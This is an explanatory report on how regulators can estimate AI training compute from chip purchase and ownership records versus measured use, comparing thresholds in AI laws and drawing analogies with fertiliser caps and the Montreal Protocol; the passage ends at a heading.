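# Counting AI Training Compute from Purchase Records and from Actual Use

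## Chips, capacity and operations: the quantities involved

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers use it to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and guidelines from the European Commission use 10^23 operations as part of the test for whether a model is general-purpose. Officials can't determine this number from the finished model, so they have to work it out from other evidence: the chips that a company bought or rented, the company's own account of what it trained, or the meters and logs in the building where the chips run. These sources measure different things, so the resulting figures for the same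 company can differ by more than a factor of ten, even if every document is accurate.

### From chips to a working model

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for high-end data-centre chips. The graphics cards in gaming computers can do similar arithmetic but exchange data with one another more slowly, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses that difference to distinguish the two. Fast connections matter because a large model needs hundreds or thousands of chips working on one job. A set of chips that works as a single system is called a cluster, and it is usually in one data centre because distance slows the traffic between chips.

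The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with a fixed scheme for combining them. Training sets the parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over a very large and varied body of data. For a language model, this is mostly text cut into short pieces called tokens. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of data to teach the model a task or a style of answering. It has usually taken far less computation than pre-training, though some developers have begun to use more computation in the later stages.

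Inference is running the trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a question, without changing its parameters. A single inference takes far fewer operations than a training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, cites an estimate for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, of 3 × 10^23 operations for training and 3 × 10^11 for one inference. A trillion inferences would therefore take as many operations as the training, and a service with hundreds of millions of users can exceed that number. The same chips can do both training and inference, so a chip count doesn't show which they were used for.

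### Why regulators count operations

Large training runs are expensive, so a rule that applies only above a high compute count affects wealthy companies. Pistillo and colleagues regard this as a main advantage, because small firms, universities and individual researchers are exempt without having to prove anything.

Training also needs equipment that is hard to hide. Shavit describes runs that occupy specialised chips for weeks or months and leave "a large physical and logistical footprint". Chips are much easier to track than data sets, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy. Each chip is in one place at a time and, as Sastry and colleagues stress, comes from a supply chain that a handful of companies dominate.

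A developer has to settle the size of a training run before it starts, because it must reserve the chips and find the money, whereas it can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will cross a threshold. They infer this from the planning that such a large expense requires, since companies publish little about their schedules.

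Counting training compute matters because, on average, models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. But the link is loose and changes over time, because better algorithms get the same performance out of fewer operations. The count also doesn't show what a model is for. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer examination, and that risk should be judged in that examination. This seems right, and it means the count can be less precise. An error of 20% rarely changes whether a model should be examined more closely, while an error of a factor of ten usually does.

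### Operations, speed and chip-hours

Training compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP (the plural is also FLOP). Each is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s, and one teraFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, a chip's speed to the car's speed, and the chip's peak performance to the car's top speed. Manufacturers write "FLOPS" for speed, which is easy to confuse with a number of operations.

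Peak performance is a chip's highest theoretical speed. It depends on the number format, because a chip processes short numbers faster than long ones. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA, peaks at 989 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and at about twice that with 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA's specification page lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the 16-bit format, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips parameters that the developer has set to zero in a regular pattern. An NVIDIA white paper shows the same doubling. An official who uses the specification page's figure for a run without sparsity overstates the capacity of every H100 by a factor of two.

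Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a workload achieves. In language model training, it is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues. Parts of the chip spend time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for another calculation to finish. A chip can therefore work on a training run every hour of the month and still perform only 40% of the operations that its peak would allow.

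A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, regardless of how much computation it performs. Cloud companies bill in chip-hours, and Shavit notes that a rule on training could use them directly. Chip-hours are easy to count, but they don't specify the type of chip. The A100, the H100's predecessor, peaks at 312 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so at equal utilisation it performs less than a third as many operations per hour as an H100. To convert chip-hours into FLOP, an official needs to know the type of chip, the number format and the utilisation. Purchase records usually show only the type of chip.

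### Four quantities, one inside another

Much confusion about training compute comes from using "compute" for four different amounts. Each amount after the first is part of the one above it in the table.

| Quantity | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The most computation that a set of chips could do in a stated period | Purchase records and rental records |
| Computation performed | Everything the chips did in that period, for any purpose | Measurement on site |
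| Computation spent on training | Pre-training, fine-tuning and experimental runs, for all models together | Measurement on site, read alongside the developer's account of its jobs |
| Computation attributed to one model | The share that a rule assigns to a particular model | The developer's declaration |

A purchase record, such as an invoice or an export licence, gives the number and type of chips. An official can multiply the number of chips by the capacity of each to get their total capacity. A rental record adds the customer and the dates. Neither record shows whether the chips were heavily used or idle. Measurements taken where the chips run can show this, but a total count of operations does not separate training from other uses. To separate them, the official depends heavily on the developer, who knows which jobs contributed to which model and has an interest in the result.

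The claim by Sastry and colleagues that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" fits the quantities at the top of the table better than those at the bottom. People can count chips, but how much computation belongs to a model depends partly on a definition, and Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard. Published estimates of "training compute" usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning, whereas the AI Act counts more broadly.

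The four amounts fit inside one another only if they cover the same chips over the same period. Ownership is a poor guide to which chips a developer uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, reports that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024. OpenAI rented what it used, and press reports put its spending that year at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Counting only the chips it had bought would have missed almost all of this compute. Counting all the chips SpaceX owns could cause the opposite error, because it rents some of its data-centre capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. The capacity relevant to a developer's training is that of the chips it owns plus those it rents from others, minus those it rents out.

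### An invented developer

A hypothetical developer owns 20,000 H100-class chips and neither rents chips from others nor rents any out. Each chip has a peak performance of 989 teraFLOP/s. During one year, the developer uses 16,000 of the chips for 90 days, at 40% utilisation, to train a model with 400 billion parameters on about 20.5 trillion tokens. The model is dense, so it uses every parameter to process every token. The developer honestly declares this run to the regulator.

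The figures resemble a real case. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100s, and Erben and colleagues estimate that the training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The hypothetical fleet is small by industry standards. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to around 20 million H100s, a thousand times that of the hypothetical fleet.

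An official who has only the purchase records starts from the peak and multiplies by the number of seconds in a year:

20,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The declared run comes from the same kind of multiplication, with the smaller number of chips, the 90 days and the utilisation put in:

16,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 7.78 million seconds × 0.40 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP

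The first figure is a ceiling on the number of operations the chips can perform in a year. With 16-bit arithmetic, they cannot reach 10^27 FLOP in that time however they are arranged, so the official can rule out a run of that size without visiting the site. With 8-bit arithmetic, the ceiling doubles to about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the same run becomes theoretically possible. The ceiling is not an estimate of actual use, and the declared run is about a thirteenth of it.

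That ratio is the product of two factors. The run used about 35 million of the year's 175 million chip-hours, or roughly a fifth, and the chips ran at 40% of their peak during those hours. Multiplying the two gives about a thirteenth. The official can correct for the second factor by assuming that all 20,000 chips work at 40% utilisation all year, which gives 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, still five times the declared run. The chips could have trained four more models of the same size, and neither the purchase records nor the declaration would show whether they did.

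A gap between the compute a developer's chips could supply and the compute its big training run used can easily have innocent explanations. Chips stand idle before installation, between jobs and during repairs. Some workloads reach lower utilisation than the big run did. Researchers also test ideas on smaller, unreleased models, and some chips may be used all year for inference, answering customers' queries.

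Gaps of this size occur in real accounts. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. The estimate covers spending rather than operations, at one company in one year, but Epoch AI has since described a similar pattern at other laboratories. So a declared run that amounts to a fifth of what a fleet could plausibly have done is not suspicious by itself. Capacity also need not grow at the same rate as training runs. Epoch AI made this point when explaining why OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. It observed that companies had kept building data centres while the growth of their training runs slowed, which left more computing power available for each run. It expected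 that runs would probably start growing again.

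## Choosing whether to limit what is bought or what is used

A rule on AI compute can apply to chips or to what a developer does with them. A purchase limit restricts how many chips a company may own, or requires the company to report them, whatever they are for. A use limit applies to the operations used to train a model, however many chips the developer has.

Suppose a government wants to control models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A use limit would not affect the invented developer, whose declared run took 4.9 × 10^25, about half that number. A purchase limit with the same aim would have to stop companies from owning enough chips to reach 10^26 operations. About 8,000 H100s can do that in a year at 40% utilisation, so the developer, which owns 20,000, would be over the limit.

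### The case for limiting use

Lawmakers worry most about the few most capable models, and capability depends on how much computation goes into a single model. A developer's purchase records are the same whether it divides 10^26 operations equally among a hundred models or uses them all to train one. Each of the hundred models would get 10^24 operations, roughly three times what GPT-3 took in 2020, while the single model would get about 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

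Chips also have many uses besides large training runs. A limit of 8,000 H100s would force the invented developer to give up 12,000 chips. It could still complete its run on the remaining chips in 180 days instead of 90, but during that time it would have none for serving customers or testing ideas. The limit also would not reliably prevent a run above 10^26 operations, because it restricts only how fast a company can train a model. If 8,000 chips perform 10^26 operations in one year, they can perform twice as many in two.

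The company that owns AI chips is often not the one that uses them. In 2024, OpenAI rented its chips, so a limit on its purchases would have had almost no effect on its training. The same limit on its cloud providers would have affected all their other customers as well.

The main weakness of use limits is the lack of independent evidence of how much compute developers use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves. None of them has an independent technical way to check that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its runs. Pistillo and colleagues say one advantage of training compute is that officials can verify it after training, but according to Ansari, governments have yet to build the means to do so.

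### The case for limiting purchases

A developer can understate its utilisation in its own report, but it can't easily change the records that others keep of its purchases. The seller has an invoice, the carrier has a delivery note, and customs may have a declaration. Since a handful of companies dominate the supply of AI chips, an official can get many of these records from a few places.

A purchase limit gives officials earlier warning, because the purchase record exists before training starts and chips take time to order, deliver and install. Under a use limit, officials usually learn about a run from the developer, perhaps when it is nearly over.

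A government can also apply a purchase limit without inspecting the developer's data centre or software. Companies guard details of their training methods, and states that distrust one another would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors see them.

Purchase records are most useful for ruling out large training runs. A company needs about 3,200 H100s, even at peak performance, to reach 10^26 operations in a year of 16-bit training. An official therefore doesn't need to ask a company what it trained if it has only 2,000 of these chips and rents no others. This works only if the list of chips is complete.

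Keeping the list complete gets harder after the sale. Ansari examines export limits on chips, which are purchase limits at a national border, and finds that they depend on abilities the limits don't provide. Officials would have to confirm who uses the chips and for what, detect resale through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent chips or combining many weaker ones. A sale record is therefore good evidence of where a chip first went, but weaker evidence of where it is two years later.

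### A limit on use: nitrogen on New Zealand pasture

Other fields have faced the same choice. New Zealand limits the synthetic nitrogen fertiliser that farmers spread on grazed land, because surplus nitrogen washes into rivers and groundwater. The *Resource Management (National Environmental Standards for Freshwater) Regulations 2020* cap this at 190 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare per year. The cap applies to the average over all the pasture in a connected block of land. It also applies to each hectare of that pasture, except where the farmer grows annual forage crops.

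This rule limits use because it applies to each hectare. A 100-hectare farm that is all pasture, with no forage crops, might buy fertiliser containing 15,000 kilograms of nitrogen. That averages 150 kilograms per hectare, which is within the cap. But with the same invoice, the farm would break the rule if the farmer spread everything on half the land, because those 50 hectares would get 300 kilograms each.

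Purchase receipts are still part of the evidence. By 31 July each year, dairy farms must send the regional council their fertiliser receipts for the 12 months to 30 June. They must also report the areas of land, the types of fertiliser and their nitrogen content, the amount applied per hectare and the dates of application. Other farms must obey the cap but don't currently have to report, according to the Bay of Plenty Regional Council's *Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser cap*.

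The receipts were the least useful item. The Ministry for the Environment's *Interim Regulatory Impact Statement: Options to amend regulations for farming activities* records the complaint that they don't accurately represent what a farm applied in a given 12 months. For example, a farmer can buy fertiliser in June and spread it in August, which puts the purchase and the use in different reporting years. The ministry preferred to drop the receipts and keep the reports of use, which councils rely on for enforcement.

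The reports of use were also incomplete. The ministry estimated that at most 45% of dairy farms reported in the first year, 2021–22, and between 50% and 60% in 2023. In *Freshwater national direction* (2025), the Ministry for the Environment said that compliance and reliability had since improved but that concerns about the data remained. It also asked whether to repeal the cap. The version of the regulations dated 15 January 2026 retains both the cap and the receipts. New Zealand has since replaced the parent Act, but councils continue monitoring and enforcement under the old Act during the transition, according to the New Zealand Government's *New planning laws receive Royal assent* (2026).

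For the country as a whole, purchases were a much better guide to actual use. The 2025 consultation cites a 12% fall in fertiliser sales between 2020 and 2022, and a fall of about 10% in the amount that farmers told the national statistics office they had applied. Differences in storage and timing largely cancel out across thousands of farms. A disclosure statement for a 2020 bill, published by New Zealand Legislation, proposed that fertiliser companies report to the government. It argued that the government could use their figures to tell whether the policy was working, without the cost of collecting reports from each farm.

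The fertiliser cap and a compute threshold both target concentration. Nitrogen does more harm when a farmer puts too much of it in one place, and computation matters more to regulators when a developer puts a lot of it into one model. A purchase total can hide the concentration in both cases. Both also involve a conversion problem, because the amount of nitrogen in a tonne of fertiliser depends on the product, and the number of operations a chip performs in an hour depends on the model of chip.

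The comparison with fertiliser doesn't hold for storage, because a farmer can spread unused nitrogen the next year but a developer can't save a chip's idle hours for later. A full list of a developer's chips therefore sets a firm upper limit on what those chips can do in a year. A year's fertiliser receipts don't set a firm limit on what a farm spreads, because it may have stock left over from earlier years. But the list of chips has to include those from earlier years, since chips last for years, unlike fertiliser, which works only once.

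A hectare is also easier to define than a model. Its boundaries are on a map, while what counts as one model's training depends on how the rule is worded. However, very few companies train models near the thresholds in AI laws, so a regulator could follow up each missing report in person, whereas New Zealand's councils have had to chase missing reports from thousands of farmers.

One objection to the cap also applies to compute. The 2025 consultation points out that the cap controls an input and may not reflect actual damage, since fertiliser above the limit can do little harm if it is managed well, while bad management can cause a lot of harm even below the limit. The regulations partly address this by letting farmers apply to exceed the cap with an expert's report stating that no more nitrogen would reach the water than if the farm used good practice within the cap. Exceeding the cap therefore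 leads to an examination of the harm itself, which is how Pistillo and colleagues want compute thresholds to work. The objection is even stronger against a limit on purchases, because buying is one step further from the damage than use.

### A limit on supply: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, instead limits how much of these chemicals each country makes and imports, without counting how people use them. The chemicals went into refrigerators, spray cans and foam all over the world, so counting use would have meant inspecting homes and workshops. Far fewer factories made the chemicals, and customs officers could count what crossed a border.

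*Article 1* of the Montreal Protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports (UNEP Ozone Secretariat). Production is the amount made, minus any the country destroys by an approved method and any that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. If a country makes 1,000 tonnes, destroys 50, turns 100 into other chemicals, imports 300 and exports 400, its production is 850 tonnes and its consumption is 750. The treaty's limits apply to successive 12-month periods (*Montreal Protocol*, EUR-Lex).

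"Consumption" here means supply. A tonne of a controlled substance counts when it enters the country's market, even if it stays in a warehouse for years. The definition of a controlled substance leaves out chemicals already inside a manufactured product, so an imported refrigerator doesn't count towards the importing country's total. A rule on chips would need a similar decision about chips that arrive inside finished servers. Leaving those out would be a serious mistake, because data centres buy most of their AI chips in that form.

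The Montreal approach is practical because there are few producers, which is also true of the chip market. Its formula carries over too, with the chips a developer rents counted as imports and those it rents out counted as exports.

The analogy with ozone-depleting chemicals is weaker when it comes to harm. A kilogram of a particular chemical does about the same damage whoever releases it, so total supply is a good measure of eventual harm. The same amount of computation can be used to train one very capable model, train hundreds of small ones or answer customers' questions, and a national total doesn't distinguish between these uses.

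Chips last for years, so a country can obey a constant annual limit on imports while the computation it can do each year keeps growing. If it imports 5,000 chips a year and scraps none, it has 20,000 after four years. To cap yearly computation, a supply limit would have to cover the accumulated stock of chips.

To claim deductions for chemicals that are destroyed or used as raw materials, a country has to know what happened to them after production, so even this supply limit needs some evidence about use. The exempt share can stay small in a treaty that aims to phase out most uses. But a government that worries only about the largest training runs would want to exempt most uses of chips. Epoch AI estimated that about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing costs in 2024, which exclude inference, went to the final training runs of models it released. To enforce a purchase limit with exemptions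 on that scale, officials would have to measure use.

### What AI rules count

Most AI laws and bills with a compute threshold count the operations used to train a model. The table below also gives a rough equivalent in chips, assuming H100s running at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | H100s that reach it in a year | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
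| US Executive Order 14110, model trigger | Operations used to train a model | 10^26 | 8,000 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, cluster trigger | Peak speed of a cluster | 10^20 FLOP/s | Not applicable: 101,000 chips meet it at once | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Cumulative training compute of a model | 10^25 | 800 | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Operations used to train a model, and their cost | 10^26 and $100 million | 8,000 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
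| California SB 53 | Operations used to train a model | 10^26 | 8,000 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Operations used to train a model | 10^26 | 8,000 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Treaty text proposed in November 2025 | Operations used to train a model, alongside controls on chips | Monitoring from 10^22, ban above 10^24 | 1 for monitoring, 80 for the ban | Proposal |

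The invented run of 4.9 × 10^25 operations is nearly five times the European threshold and about half the American ones. The model would face the European duties for models with "systemic risk", such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but the California and New York laws would not cover it. The proposed treaty would ban the run, which is 49 times the permitted maximum.

SB 1047 is the only entry that adds a cost threshold. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the bill began with a threshold of 10^26 operations alone, and the version that passed the legislature also required the computation to have cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A cost test makes a limit on use depend partly on something close to purchase evidence. It also means that the rule may eventually stop covering the same training run, because chips get cheaper and the run's cost could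 fall below the threshold.

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations has the reverse problem. According to Ansari, training compute for leading systems doubles about every six months, so a threshold that once covered only the largest models soon covers many more. Article 51 allows the Commission to update the European threshold but sets no formula. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10^26, which would exclude the invented model, and reviewing it regularly.

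Treaties can build in such changes too. Under the Montreal Protocol, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* tightened the limits on one family of chemicals by changing a figure in a formula from 3.1 to 2.8. The parties based the change on scientific assessments that the treaty already provided for. A compute threshold needs a comparable procedure, but it may have to be raised as typical training runs grow or lowered as algorithms improve.

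### The two triggers of Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first rule to set a compute threshold for AI, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Its reporting rules covered both the compute used and the hardware held. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report it, whether or not they were training anything on it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

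A cluster counted as large if its theoretical maximum speed reached 10^20 operations per second and the connections between its machines exceeded 100 gigabits per second. The condition about connections served to pick out machines that can work together on one training run. With H100s at their 16-bit peak, the speed threshold corresponds to

10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip) ≈ 101,000 chips

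The hypothetical developer's 20,000 chips have a combined peak of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a fifth of the threshold. The number format doesn't change this result, since even at the 8-bit peak it would take around 50,500 chips to meet the threshold.

The developer would therefore have had no duty to report its cluster, even if all 20,000 chips were in one building. Yet in a year at 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times the model threshold. If the developer used all the chips to train a single model, the training run would pass 10^26 operations after about 146 days.

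The mismatch arises because the cluster trigger measures operations per second, while the other trigger measures total operations. A cluster of 101,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The cluster trigger covered owners who could train such a model within a month but missed those who would need five months. To cover every owner who could do it within a year, the government would have had to set the trigger at about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a twelfth of the actual figure.

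Such a low trigger would be hard to justify as a limit on what companies may buy. It would be much easier to defend as a reporting requirement, because filing a report is a small burden for an owner that could afford 8,000 H100s. The government would then know which companies could have trained a model above 10^26 operations, and could ask those that declared none how they had used their chips. With the cluster trigger at 10^20 operations per second, the invented developer could have trained such a model without declaring it, and the government would have had no report of its chips to prompt a question.

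Ansari regards the order as evidence that governments can administer reporting rules based on compute, but concedes that nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to deceive. This is a fair reading. The order showed that a government could write both duties into one rule, but it was in force for only 15 months, too short a time to show how often the two sets of reports would disagree.

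### A treaty covering both chips and training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most restrictive text in the table. It is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring.

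These numbers are so low that purchase records can't rule out much. At 40% utilisation, 80 H100s reach 10^24 operations in a year, and a single one passes 10^22 in about ten months. The invented developer's whole fleet would break the ban in 35 hours. A company that owns a few hundred chips could have broken the treaty many times over, and only evidence of use can show whether it did.

The draft therefore limits how chips are used rather than how many are bought, and it relies on chip records to keep that use where inspectors can measure it. It would track new chips through the concentrated supply chain to make sure that nobody smuggles them out of the monitored system. Inspectors would verify what the chips do inside monitored facilities, beginning with whether they are running existing models or training new ones.

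Measuring use is the harder part. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chips, are also the least developed. Until they exist, inspectors would have to rely more on tracking the chips, and the low threshold leaves little room for error. Epoch AI estimates the world's computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for 250,000 sets of 80 chips. One missing set would be a tiny fraction of the world's supply but enough for a prohibited run.

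A national law with a threshold of 10^26 can work despite much larger gaps in its chip records, because a company would have to hide thousands of chips to conceal the training of a covered model. Such a law would probably work best if it limited use and required reports of large chip holdings as a check on the declarations. At lower thresholds, more owners could cross the limit, so an official can conclude less from the size of a fleet alone.

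## Counting from chip sales and ownership records

A regulator can check declarations against chip holdings only if it knows what each company holds every year. Invoices alone don't show this, because they leave out the chips a company later sells or scraps. The regulator needs to take the number of chips each company had at the start of the year, add deliveries, and subtract the chips that left.

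### Building the account

The invented developer owned 20,000 H100-class chips throughout the year of its training run. It might have reached that number over the previous year like this:

| Entry | Chips | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 9,000 | The developer, or the regulator if it has last year's account |
| Deliveries | +12,500 | The server maker or other seller, and the carrier |
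| Sold to a company in the same country | −700 | The developer and the buyer |
| Sold to a company abroad | −500 | The developer, customs and, if the sale needs a licence, the licensing office |
| Scrapped | −300 | The developer and the recycling firm |
| Stock on 31 December | 20,000 | |

Deliveries are the easiest entry to prove because the seller wants payment and keeps the paperwork. In the first year of a new system, the opening stock is the hardest. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. An error in the opening stock carries over into every later account until somebody counts the chips on site, but it matters less over time because newer sales far exceed older ones. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since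 2024.

Deductions need closer checking than additions, because a developer that wants to look smaller has a reason to exaggerate them. If it claims to have sold 700 chips, the official should be able to find the same 700 in the buyer's account. If the developer moves chips to its own data centre abroad, they leave the country's total but stay in the developer's, because it can still train models on them.

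### From chips to a range of operations

Chip speeds differ so much that each type has to be counted separately. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, converts all types to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Counting chips without this conversion can miss much of the growth in computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that their combined computing power doubled, because the mix had shifted to faster models.

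For most chips, these ratios barely depend on the number format, since halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed. The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese company Cambricon, is an exception. Epoch AI rates it at 0.26 H100s based on its reported 8-bit speed, but the 16-bit speed in other reports would put it at about 0.35.

The format matters far more when the official turns H100s into operations. For each type, the calculation is

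number of chips × peak speed × seconds in service × utilisation

The table gives results for the invented developer's 20,000 chips over a full year. It uses Erben and colleagues' utilisation range of 20% to 60%.

| Number format | At peak | At 60% | At 40% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (989 teraFLOP/s) | 6.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit (1,979 teraFLOP/s) | 1.2 × 10^27 | 7.5 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

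Assuming 8-bit rather than 16-bit training doubles every figure, and sales records don't show which format a developer uses. Epoch AI chose 8-bit speeds for its database because it understands that major laboratories now train with them. An official who wants a safe upper limit should do the same, even though this makes it harder to rule out small companies. For example, a company with 2,000 H100s could not reach 10^26 operations in a year of 16-bit training, but it could in 8-bit training, which requires only about 1,600 chips running at peak speed.

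Even the lowest figure in the table exceeds 10^26, so the official can't rule out a run above the American thresholds.

### Where the records are incomplete

A chipmaker knows how many chips it sold but often not who has them now. NVIDIA sells many of its chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into machines and sell those to the final owner. The buyer on NVIDIA's invoice is the server maker, so the official needs the server maker's invoice to identify the owner.

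Some chips never go through an ordinary sale. Google designs its own, called TPUs, has them made through Broadcom, and doesn't publish how many it has. This leaves a large gap in sales records, because Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and most of that is TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A regulator would have to ask Google or Broadcom for the number.

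Customs records cover trade between countries, but World Trade Atlas points out that their product codes are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs. The records are more useful when an official compares those from both ends of a trade route. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as countries classifying the same goods differently, so the gap is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a measure of smuggling.

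A registry would connect these separate records. Sastry and colleagues propose one in which each chip has a unique identifier and sellers report every transfer. The invented developer's sale of 700 chips would then appear in the buyer's account under the same 700 identifiers, and neither company could leave them out unnoticed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a more modest scheme in which sellers must establish who their customers are. Both ideas depend on sellers reporting truthfully, and neither covers old chips unless their owners register them.

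### Public estimates of sales and owners

Without a registry, researchers estimate the totals from company accounts. For NVIDIA's chips, Epoch AI starts with the AI hardware revenue that NVIDIA reports each quarter. It splits this revenue among chip models using NVIDIA's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated price.

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of NVIDIA's revenue to this generation, which would amount to about 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

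Companies have occasionally published totals that allow a check on the method:

| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (the next generation), to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

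The Trainium2 figure was Epoch AI's first estimate, based mainly on what it knew of two large Amazon data centres. Epoch AI has since adopted Amazon's number. For most chips in the database, the top of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom.

These are good results for research based on public documents, but the errors are large compared with one developer's fleet. The Blackwell estimate fell short by 460,000 chips, 23 times what the invented developer owns. A regulator could use such estimates to check whether all owners' accounts add up to roughly the right total, but not to notice that one fleet was missing.

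Dividing the chips among owners adds more uncertainty. NVIDIA has said that its four or five largest customers account for around half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. Including the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Roughly a quarter of NVIDIA's total belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't list individually, many of which are probably small cloud companies.

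Even a correct ownership figure doesn't show which part of a company uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was using between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The range is wide because Google also uses its chips for cloud customers and other products, and outsiders don't know how it divides them.

### Chips that aren't running yet, or any more

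A delivered chip can't be used until it is installed in a data centre with power and cooling. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, indicated in early 2025 that about three months passed between buying chips and earning money from them. Epoch AI assumes that this delay had fallen to about five weeks by the end of the year. It estimates that CoreWeave then owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents and had 781,000 in operation, so about 8% were not yet in use.

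Rapid growth causes a bigger error than installation delays. CoreWeave's working fleet roughly tripled during 2025, from about 250,000 H100-class chips. If the fleet had grown steadily, multiplying its year-end size by twelve months would overstate its capacity for the year by about half. CoreWeave added more than three-quarters of its new power capacity in the second half of the year, so the actual overstatement is larger.

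The stock account should therefore include the date each batch of chips entered service. Suppose 5,000 of the invented developer's 20,000 chips had arrived on 1 July and taken three months to install. The fleet would have supplied 16,250 chip-years of service instead of 20,000, or 19% less.

Counting retired chips also makes the total too high. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years and doesn't subtract retired ones, which makes little difference to the world total because most chips are new. The difference could be larger for a single company with an old fleet. An official who can't establish these dates can still use the account as an upper limit, since idle and scrapped chips only make the limit too high.

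### Resale and smuggling

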